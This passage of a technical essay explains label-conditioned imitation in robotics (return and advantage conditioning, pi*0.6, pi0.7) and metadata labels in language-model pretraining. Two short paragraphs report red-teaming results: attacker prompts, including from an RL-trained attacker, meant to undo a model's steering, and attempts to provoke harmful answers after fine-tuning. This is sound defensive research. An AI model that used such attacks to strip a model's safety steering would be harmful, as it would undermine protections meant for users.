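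$$P(R\mid\text{expert},h)\;\propto\;P(R\mid h)\,e^{\kappa R}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $R$ is the future return and κ controls how strongly the method favors high returns. The method draws a return from the shifted distribution and then an action that fits the return. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to returns of 0, 50 and 100. With κ = 0.05, these probabilities become 6%, 27% and 66%. A return to which the network assigns almost no probability stays improbable unless κ is very large, which protects against asking for results that nobody in the data achieved. Training doesn't change, so the user can adjust κ afterward.

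Later work tried to compute a suitable target for each game from the recordings. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) treats the last stages of another agent's training as expert data and computes the targets from that data. It acknowledges that some tasks may have no expert data.

### The lucky gamble

Return conditioning can lead a policy to imitate lucky actions instead of better ones. Suppose a safe action always scores 5, while a gamble scores 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, so it averages 1. A user who wants the best possible result asks for 10. No recording of the safe action ended with 10, so $P(10\mid\text{safe})=0$, and a policy that fits the data perfectly always gambles. It averages 1, although the safe action would have scored 5 every time. More data doesn't help, because the policy already matches what people did when they scored 10.

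The shifted returns of the multi-game method have the same weakness. If half the recordings show each action, the method favors the gamble whenever κ is above 0.44. Keeping only the best recordings also fails if the filter is strict, because the top 5% of episodes are all lucky gambles. Keeping the top 55% works much better because it retains every safe episode, so the policy gambles only 9% of the time.

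Asking for 5 would solve this problem, but asking for a modest return doesn't always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with two gambles and a safe action that always returns 1. One of the gambles also returns 1 half the time, but its losses the other half bring its average to −2.5. The recordings contain all three actions equally often. A policy asked for a return of 1 picks this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

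In another example, from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no requested return produces the best policy. Suppose a good technique succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but people use the good one in only 10% of episodes and the bad one in the rest. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each technique then accounts for half of all successes, so a policy conditioned on success uses the good technique half the time. It succeeds in 50% of episodes, compared with 18% for plain imitation and 90% for someone who always uses the good technique. Return conditioning does much better than the average demonstrator here, but it is still limited by how often the demonstrators used the good technique.

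### What return conditioning needs from the data

Paster and colleagues prove a condition that separates requests a policy can reliably fulfill from those it cannot. Let $z$ be the requested result, and suppose some recordings achieved it. The ideal policy always achieves $z$ if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)$$

In words, once we know what the person did, learning that the episode ended in $z$ must not change our estimate of how the world responded. The gamble violates this condition because it always paid out in the recordings that scored 10, but in the real game it pays out one time in ten.

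The ESPER method therefore labels each episode with the average return of a group of similar episodes, instead of the episode's own return. It trains a network to sort episodes into groups, and penalizes that network if knowing the group helps another network predict what the world will do next. The groups should then differ in what people did, not in how lucky they were. In the opening example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe choice the label 5, so asking for the highest label selects the safe action.

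The team compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The tasks were the three-action game, the board game Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average return in each is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
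| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem. Earlier tests had mostly used Atari games and simulated robots, where the same actions nearly always have the same result.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the requested return. Let an episode have $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and let ε be the largest chance at any step that the world departs from its usual response. From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recordings must have reached exactly the requested return. If the system also lowers the target as rewards arrive, then

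$$\text{requested return}-\text{average return}\;\le\;\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

In a world without chance, ε is zero, so the policy gets what the user asks for, provided that some recordings from that starting point got it. But even a little chance can make the guarantee useless. With 100 steps, a surprise once every 10,000 steps and 1% of recordings reaching the target, the bound is 102, which is more than the highest possible return. A policy may do much better than the bound, but on some problems it can beat it by at most a constant factor.

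The bound assumes unlimited data, and real datasets may not contain the episodes that the user wants to imitate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with no randomness in which people take the most rewarding action only one time in ten. A policy trained on this data is more likely to make the wrong first move than the right one unless it is asked for a very high return. Observing such a return in a task of $H$ steps takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of single actions avoid this problem because they need examples of each good action, but not of a whole episode made up of them.

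For the same reason, return conditioning generally can't combine one person's good beginning with another's good ending. Suppose some Minecraft players mine iron but never smelt it, while others start with iron in their inventory and make tools. No recording shows a player going from an empty inventory to an iron tool, so a policy that starts with an empty inventory and is asked for the tool has no examples to imitate.

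Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving across a plane. Some scripted recordings went from the starting area to the top, and others went from the left side to the goal. A memoryless policy given the target return still reached the goal nearly as often as methods that estimate values, because it followed the common route until it met the recordings that led to the goal. Decision Transformer failed completely because its history matched the recordings that went to the top. When a third group of recordings led from the start in the wrong direction, the memoryless policy failed too, so its earlier success came from imitating the majority rather than from the target return.

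Return conditioning works better when the demonstrators are already good. On 25 human demonstrations of a simulated pen-handling task, Decision Transformer outperformed the value-based methods, which had too little data to work well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare return conditioning with training on only the best episodes. The two have similar guarantees. Return conditioning can learn how the world works from weak episodes, but its prediction problem is harder.

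### Better than expected

A return mixes the quality of an action with everything else that affected the episode, including how easy the situation was. An average action from an easy starting point can end with a higher score than a brilliant one from a hard starting point. The advantage of an action corrects for this by comparing what followed with what usually follows from the same situation:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1}r_i+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

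Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $V(s)$ is the average future return from situation $s$. The formula uses the actual rewards for $N$ steps, then $V$ for the rest of the episode.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, applied this idea to a robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. They trained a separate network to predict $V$ from recordings, with a reward of −1 for every step and a large penalty for failure. In a successful episode, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left, and an action has a positive advantage if it makes faster progress toward success than usual. During training, the policy receives "Advantage: positive" before predicting an action whose advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. At run time, it always receives "Advantage: positive".

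In the gambling example, if people choose each action equally often, the average return is 3, so the safe action has an advantage of +2. If the gamble takes longer than $N$ steps to pay out, the value network still predicts a return of 1 after $N$ steps, so the gamble gets an advantage of −2. The labels then correctly favor the safe action.

If the gamble pays out within the $N$ steps, the advantage includes the result, and a winning gamble gets +7. A threshold of zero still limits the damage, because all the safe choices count as positive but only one gamble in ten does. The policy picks the safe action 91% of the time and averages 4.6. But with a threshold above +2, only winning gambles count as positive, and the policy again always gambles. Advantage conditioning reduces the influence of luck without removing it.

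Both cases can arise in π\*0.6. When the team tuned it for a task, $N$ was 50 steps, or one second of movement. During the earlier, broader training, $N$ covered the rest of the episode, so each label depended on how one attempt turned out. Amin and colleagues call this a "higher variance" estimate and report that it worked well with large amounts of varied data. They set the thresholds so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive in broad training, and generally about 40% of the robot's own attempts did in tuning. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used only 10% in tuning, because good demonstrations of that task had already produced a reliable but slow policy.

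A short window also makes it possible to combine the behavior of different people. When a Minecraft player picks up iron, the value network can predict the average result for everyone who has iron, including those who go on to make tools. Mining iron then gets a positive label even if that player never uses it. If $N$ covers the whole episode, this benefit disappears because the label depends on what that player did next.

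The policy imitates the robot's own attempts as well as people. After broad training on human demonstrations, the robot practiced each task, and Amin and colleagues added its attempts to the data, each with advantage labels. An expert sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The team labeled all of these corrections positive, whatever the value network predicted, because they trusted the expert, so those labels don't reflect a measured result.

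Adding practice data more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also compare π\*0.6 with a method that gives weak actions less weight instead of labeling them. On the same laundry data, that method succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than π\*0.6. It also started from a model whose broad training did not include advantage labels, so the labels used in tuning may not explain the whole difference.

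### Speed, quality and mistakes in π0.7

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, which takes more detailed labels and needs no tuning for each task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) trained it on recordings that designers often discard, including clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier robot policies. The company's announcement, also titled *π0.7* (2026), explains that such data would ordinarily risk teaching the model worse actions, but the labels make it usable.

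Each episode comes with up to three labels about how it went:

- Speed is the length of the episode in steps, rounded to the nearest 500. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, 2,000 steps last 40 seconds.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that a human annotator gives the episode.
- The mistake label records whether the robot made an error in the present stretch, such as missing an object or doing the wrong part of the task. Annotators mark these stretches by hand.

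The model's instructions include the labels as text, alongside the task and the next step. For example, they might give the task as peeling vegetables and the next step as picking up the peeler, with labels for a speed of 8,000, a quality of 5 and no mistake.

Ai and colleagues argue that without such information, the model would average the different ways of doing a task. A flow-matching policy like π0.7 might instead switch between good and bad ways. Labels address both problems by identifying which kind of episode the network is predicting.

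During training, the team left out all three labels in 15% of examples and also dropped each label separately with 5% probability. If these choices were independent, the model saw all three labels in about 73% of examples. It also learned to act with some or all of the labels missing. For π\*0.6, the team had omitted the advantage label 30% of the time.

At run time, Ai and colleagues always request a quality of 5 and no mistake. They request a speed at the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, so 15% of the recorded episodes were at least that fast. This is cautious because asking for the shortest recorded episode would leave the network with almost no examples to learn from. Episodes that meet every request can still be rare. If 20% of episodes had a quality of 5, and quality were unrelated to speed, only 3% would meet both requests. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes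 often contain fewer mistakes, which makes the combination more common.

### Classifier-free guidance

Omitting labels during training also makes it possible to strengthen a request. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, compares what the network would do with the labels and without them, then exaggerates the difference. While π0.7 turns noise into an action, each step follows

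$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid o,C)+\beta\Big(\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid o,C)-\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid o,C_{\text{uncond}})\Big)$$

where $o$ contains the recent observations, $C$ is the full set of instructions and $C_{\text{uncond}}$ is the same set without the labels. The gradient $\nabla_a$ points toward more probable actions. Ai and colleagues use values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 for the strength β.

The formula roughly corresponds to sampling from

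$$\hat\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o,C)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,C)}{\pi(a\mid o,C_{\text{uncond}})}\right)^{\beta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction measures how much more common the requested labels are after this action than after people's actions in general. Suppose a quick grasp has a probability of 20% without labels and 40% with them. Guidance raises it to 70% with β = 1.3 and to 85% with β = 2.2, so the policy uses the quick grasp more often than even the people with the best labels did.

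The paper on π\*0.6 writes the formula with the unlabeled policy first, so β = 1 means using the label without guidance. In the π0.7 formula, β = 0 means the same thing. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance can push movements to the edge of what the data contain and make the robot overly aggressive, so they relied mainly on the advantage threshold and added moderate guidance where it helped.

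### Eight models that fold laundry

A single π0.7 model roughly matched the separately tuned π\*0.6 models on their own tasks, and it completed more successful attempts per hour at varied laundry and box building. Ai and colleagues also trained a version without the three labels and another without any attempts by earlier policies. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks, especially in speed. The full model had learned from recordings of π\*0.6 practicing these tasks, so some of its skill comes from imitating robots that had already improved on the human demonstrations they learned from.

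An experiment that used only human demonstrations shows more clearly what the labels do. Ai and colleagues took operators' recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts and graded them by speed and fold quality. They made four datasets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of the recordings, and trained two models from scratch on each, one with labels and one without.

Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, although the average quality of the recordings fell. Adding weaker recordings could make a model worse if it was trained without labels. The paper's text gives no success rates for the eight models, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

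Labels predictably help when the data include poor folding, because the labeled model can be asked for good folding. But a labeled model trained on all the recordings also did better than a labeled model trained on only the best 30%. Both could be asked for good folding, so the first model must have learned something useful from the weaker recordings, perhaps how cloth moves or how to recover from a bad grasp. This agrees with what Brandfonbrener and colleagues expected of return conditioning, and it is a reason to keep weak data when someone can label it. However, the comparison covers only one task, and adding recordings changed both the amount and the variety of the data.

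### Whom a request for quality selects

Asking the policy for a good result doesn't necessarily make it imitate a good demonstrator. When each episode gets a single score, most of the best episodes can come from average people if the dataset includes enough of them, since some may have had an easy start, good luck or an unusually good day. An advantage or mistake label picks out moments within an episode, so a poor operator's one clean grasp counts as much as an expert's.

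A policy that imitates only the good moments in its data can produce a complete performance that nobody gave. Suppose folding a shirt has five stages, and every operator does each stage well 40% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 1% of recordings go well from beginning to end. A policy conditioned on making no mistakes at every stage might do all five well every time, even though every operator usually makes several mistakes.

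The combination only works if the pieces fit together. Two expert operators may fold a shirt differently and both receive a 5, in which case the identical labels don't keep the policy from starting with one operator's fold and continuing with the other's. To stay with one fold, the policy has to rely on its current observations and memory, which in π0.7 consists of six past frames, one second apart. A request can also combine labels that never occur together in the recordings. If the fast operators all received a 3 and those who received a 5 were all slow, the result of requesting fast work of quality 5 depends on how the network generalizes.

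A score, like a filter, can select people by their goals as well as their skill. For example, asking the policy for many crafting tables favors players who wanted tables over players who were exploring. Web video usually has no score, so someone has to choose one first.

Labels also cover only what the annotators looked for. In the laundry experiment, they graded speed and the quality of the fold. Suppose some operators save time by slamming the drawers, so the robot slams a drawer in 10% of all recordings but in 30% of the fast ones with good folds. Asking for speed and quality would then raise the rate of slamming to 30%, and guidance with β = 1.3 would raise it to about 71%. Annotators could add a label for gentle handling, but only if they had noticed that slamming mattered.

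## Labels for source and quality in language-model pretraining

Language-model developers have tested labels on far more data than robotics researchers have. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text mostly from the web. Web text poses the same problem as web video, because a single network learns to predict text by authors who know their subject and check their facts as well as text by those who guess or joke.

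*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model trained only on Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer the source from the text so far, as a history-conditioned policy infers who is acting. Suppose 90% of the text comes from Wikipedia, and a prompt contains three casual sentences that are each five times as common on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The probability that the source is Wikipedia falls from 90% to about 7%, so the model continues in the style of Reddit.

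A label replaces this inference. During training, the developer puts the source's name before each document, and the model learns to predict the text given that source. At run time, the user puts the name of the desired source before the prompt. Ideally, the model then infers nothing about the source from the three casual sentences, because the label already identifies it.

### From control codes to preference labels

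CTRL, a language model from 2019, used labels called control codes. Castillo and colleagues write that the codes came from structure the text already had, such as its web address or the section of Reddit it appeared in. A user could choose a code to set the subject or style.

DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests, on contestants' correct and incorrect solutions, with each solution labeled as one or the other. The labels also gave the problem's difficulty rating and topics. At run time, the system always used the "correct" label but chose the difficulty and topics at random so that its many attempts at a problem would differ.

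In 2023, Korbak and colleagues moved quality labels into pretraining. They marked each segment of text as good or bad according to an automatic score meant to reflect human preferences, and after training asked the model for text marked good. The method reduced undesirable output, even for prompts designed to provoke it, and preserved performance on other tasks. Their models were small, with around 100 million parameters.

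### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled each web page with the name of its website, which takes no extra effort to collect. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, using the labels for the first 90% of training and removing them for the last 10%. The model averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels. Without labels, it took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Each result comes from a single training run.

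The test questions had no labels, so the labels must have improved what the model learned, not only what a user could request. The unlabeled final stage of training was essential, because a model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

Supplying a label at run time raised the average a little more, to 57.2%. The team invented a plausible website for each test, such as a trivia site for general-knowledge questions. On common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a real trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address reduced toxic output from both models, but more from the one trained with labels.

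The labels didn't need to be meaningful during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so they think the labels help by grouping related documents. For video, an arbitrary number for each channel might therefore work as well as its name. But the invented websites presumably worked at run time because their names contained words the model had learned. With random strings, a user has to know each website's string and can't request a website that doesn't exist.

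### Which labels help

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of similar size on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with labels on 90% of the text throughout training. A model trained with full web addresses as labels matched the ordinary model's final average score after 60 billion tokens, but only when five worked examples preceded each test question. Without the examples, the final averages were almost equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

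Labels for quality, or for topic and format, did not speed up learning. Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit. The team's version of Gao's method did no better than ordinary training, which they suggest may be because the data, models or test software were different.

A label that doesn't speed up learning can still help steer the model. Fan and colleagues trained a model with topic and format labels, and its average score rose from 46.7% to 47.5% when they put a suitable topic and format before the test questions.

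Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) revised the finding about quality and topic in a follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*. They noticed that the quality label had only three levels, because the dataset had already excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5. When the score kept one decimal place, it sped up learning about as much as an address did. Free-form topic descriptions written by a language model saved 20% of the tokens, although a fixed list of 576 combinations of topic and format had saved none. They conclude that labels must be fine-grained. However, the number of categories can't be the whole explanation, since the useful quality score had only about 26 values, far fewer than the fixed list.

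Fan and colleagues also tested whether labels help a model distinguish authors. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to identify which of 13 journalists had written a newspaper article. In a middle layer, the classifiers did best on models trained with web addresses or detailed topics, although no label had named an author. In later layers, the classifiers were always right, so the models could tell these journalists apart by their writing alone.

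Large released models have also been trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that received labels for each document's content type, language, subject area and source during pretraining. The model first learned to predict these labels along with the text, and later used them only as input.

### When the label is missing

The need for worked examples fits an explanation from Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by a choice between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training sentences carried the labels, and the other half had blanks in their place. They then gave each model the start of a new, unlabeled sentence and checked whether it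 completed the sentence grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To continue a sentence $x$ with $y$ when the label $j$ is missing, a model has to do two things:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,j)$$

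When no label is given, the model has to infer one from the text and then predict what follows under that label. Training with labels makes the prediction easier to learn but leaves the model worse at inferring the label. Given only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels nearly always failed. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity could also hardly identify the grammar from a short beginning. With a longer beginning, the grammar is easy to infer, and the models trained with one or three labels did better than the unlabeled one, though the model trained with all five gained almost nothing.

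This trade-off did not show up in the training loss. Tested without labels, all four models had nearly the same loss at every sentence position the researchers checked. The failure appeared only when the models had to continue from their own output, as a policy constantly does. Leaving out the labels in half of the training examples did not prevent the failure.

A policy that learns from labeled video and then runs without labels may be worse at inferring who is acting than one trained without labels. VPT would be especially vulnerable because of its short memory. A policy that always receives labels at run time, as π0.7 does, avoids this problem.

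Researchers could measure this for video by adapting the design of *MAPLE* (2026), which compares language models trained with and without a page's address, country and continent, and tests them with and without the same information. This separates the effect of training with labels from the effect of receiving one at test time.

The label can also go after the document, so that the model has to infer it from the text. Fan and colleagues found that this saved 20% of the training tokens when the label was a coarse quality score or a detailed topic. Placing the label last trains the inference that Higuchi and colleagues found lacking, but users can't steer the model with a label that comes after the text.

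Castillo and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their model, Mancelle-3B, learns from 844 kinds of label that describe the content of the next 256 or so tokens, so the labels can change within a document. A separate part of the network processes the labels, and the text cannot alter its output. The model also learns to predict the labels of the next stretch, and it uses these predictions if the user supplies no labels.

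To test whether hostile prompts could undo the steering, the researchers steered models toward a concept and had another language model write additions to the prompt meant to remove it. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while an ordinary model steered by an instruction in the prompt kept 26%. A model that learned to follow such instructions only in fine-tuning kept 85%. But against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model lost 21 of 47 concepts, while Mancelle-3B lost only 2 of 37.

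A policy's own mistakes resemble a hostile prompt, because they make its history look like a novice's. A separate input for labels might keep the policy imitating an expert after a mistake, though this experiment tested only text. The separate input would probably help less if the policy predicted its own labels, because those predictions would depend on the same history. Labeling also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about half as much as pretraining if they had used each document only once.

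### Quality and safety labels

Labeling documents by quality, rather than by source, can also help. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before each document. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labeling only the mathematics and code in its training data. Its average score over eight tests rose from 43.1% to 48.7%, with the largest gain on school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 50.2%.

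A related experiment continued training an existing model, and the benefit disappeared when the user did not supply a label at run time. The model had apparently learned to distinguish good text from bad without becoming better by default. This may explain why coarse quality labels looked useless to Fan and colleagues, who mostly tested their models without supplying labels.

When Cui and colleagues extended the labels from 15% of the data to all of it, the average score rose only from 53.1% to 53.2%. They think the grades are less reliable for general web pages than for mathematics and code. Replacing the one-word label with a written critique raised the average to 55.7%, though it lowered the score on one mathematics test.

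Labels can also mark what a model should avoid. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, so that it made up 5% of each passage, and never in safe text. At run time, without any request from the user, the system compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model assigns the tag the highest probability.

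The team then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and tried to provoke harmful answers. The attempts succeeded about 8% of the time when the tags had been part of pretraining, and about 30% when the tags had appeared only in fine-tuning. The timing of the tags may not explain the whole difference, because the 8% model had also been trained on rewritten versions of the harmful text, examples of refusals, and moral lessons. Those additions alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

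Removing the harmful text made harmful answers more common. A model trained on only the safest documents gave them 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think the first model never learned how to respond to such material. Filtering out the Minecraft vandal could cause a similar problem, since the policy might not recognize vandalism as something to avoid. If the vandal's recordings were instead kept and tagged with a warning, the system could reject actions likely to lead to the tag.

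### Captions in Minecraft

VPT's caption experiment directly tests labels on web video. Baker and colleagues divided the captioned videos into 30-second pieces. At every frame, the policy received a numerical summary of everything the player said during that piece, plus the lines just before and after. After training the policy for four passes through this data, they gave it each of seven sentences in turn and ran 1,000 five-minute games per sentence.

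Sentences about wood, dirt and water also had the intended effect, like those about exploring and seeds. Attempts to make the policy gather flowers or hunt animals failed, and a sentence about making a house had no convincing effect. The sentences that worked described activities common early in the game, while gathering flowers and hunting are rarer in the recordings. This resembles how weakly the forward KL protects minorities, although the smaller number of examples could also explain it.

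The captions were also imprecise labels. Every frame in a piece had the same text, so the policy sometimes received words the player spoke half a minute later. If a player chopped down a tree and then mentioned having enough wood, the caption described a result rather than an intention. None of the seven sentences asked for a skilled player or a particular person, so the experiment tested only whether captions can select a goal.

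### What other labels could video supply?

A video's channel is the closest equivalent of a web address. It is available for nearly every video, and the experiment with random strings suggests that a policy could learn from it without understanding the channel's name. But the user would have to find out which channels show the desired behavior.

The "clean" filter for VPT's training data removed frames with channel logos, which a policy could have used as source labels. Keeping the logos might have made the policy depend on them, and no logo would appear when it played by itself. Removing the logo from the picture and supplying the channel as a separate input would avoid this, because the user could then choose the channel at run time.

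Titles and descriptions are easier to understand but cover the whole video. If a title mentions a dragon fight that takes up five minutes of a two-hour recording, about 4% of the frames show the fight. A policy conditioned on that title would mostly imitate the walking and mining that came before it.

In competitive games, the screen sometimes shows the player's rank. A program could read the rank and give it to the policy as an input, much as chess models receive a rating. This would select players by skill more directly than a video's title does, but Minecraft's survival mode has no ranks. Outside competitive games, somebody would have to grade the play or train a network to do it.

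Missing labels would also change which people the policy imitates by default. Suppose 30% of the video has captions, and training omits a caption 10% of the time so that the policy learns to act without one. Then 73% of the training examples have no caption, 70% because the video never had one and 3% because training omitted it. A policy run without a caption would therefore imitate the captioned players only about 4% of the time, although they supply 30% of the data. If players who talk tend to be teachers, the policy would rarely imitate teachers by default. To avoid this, the designer could treat "no caption" as a label and omit both kinds of label at random. The examples without any label would then represent everyone.

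### Steering without language

The user of a language model can describe a real or imaginary source in words. Many policies trained on video have no language input, so the user has to steer them with a score, a learned code or an opening stretch of behavior. Most web video has no score, and a learned code is useful only if the user can find the right one.

A user could show the policy a few seconds of expert play and let it continue, much as one prompts a language model. A language model's prompt usually remains available for the whole answer, but the expert play would soon drop out of VPT's short memory. A code supplied at every frame would stay available.
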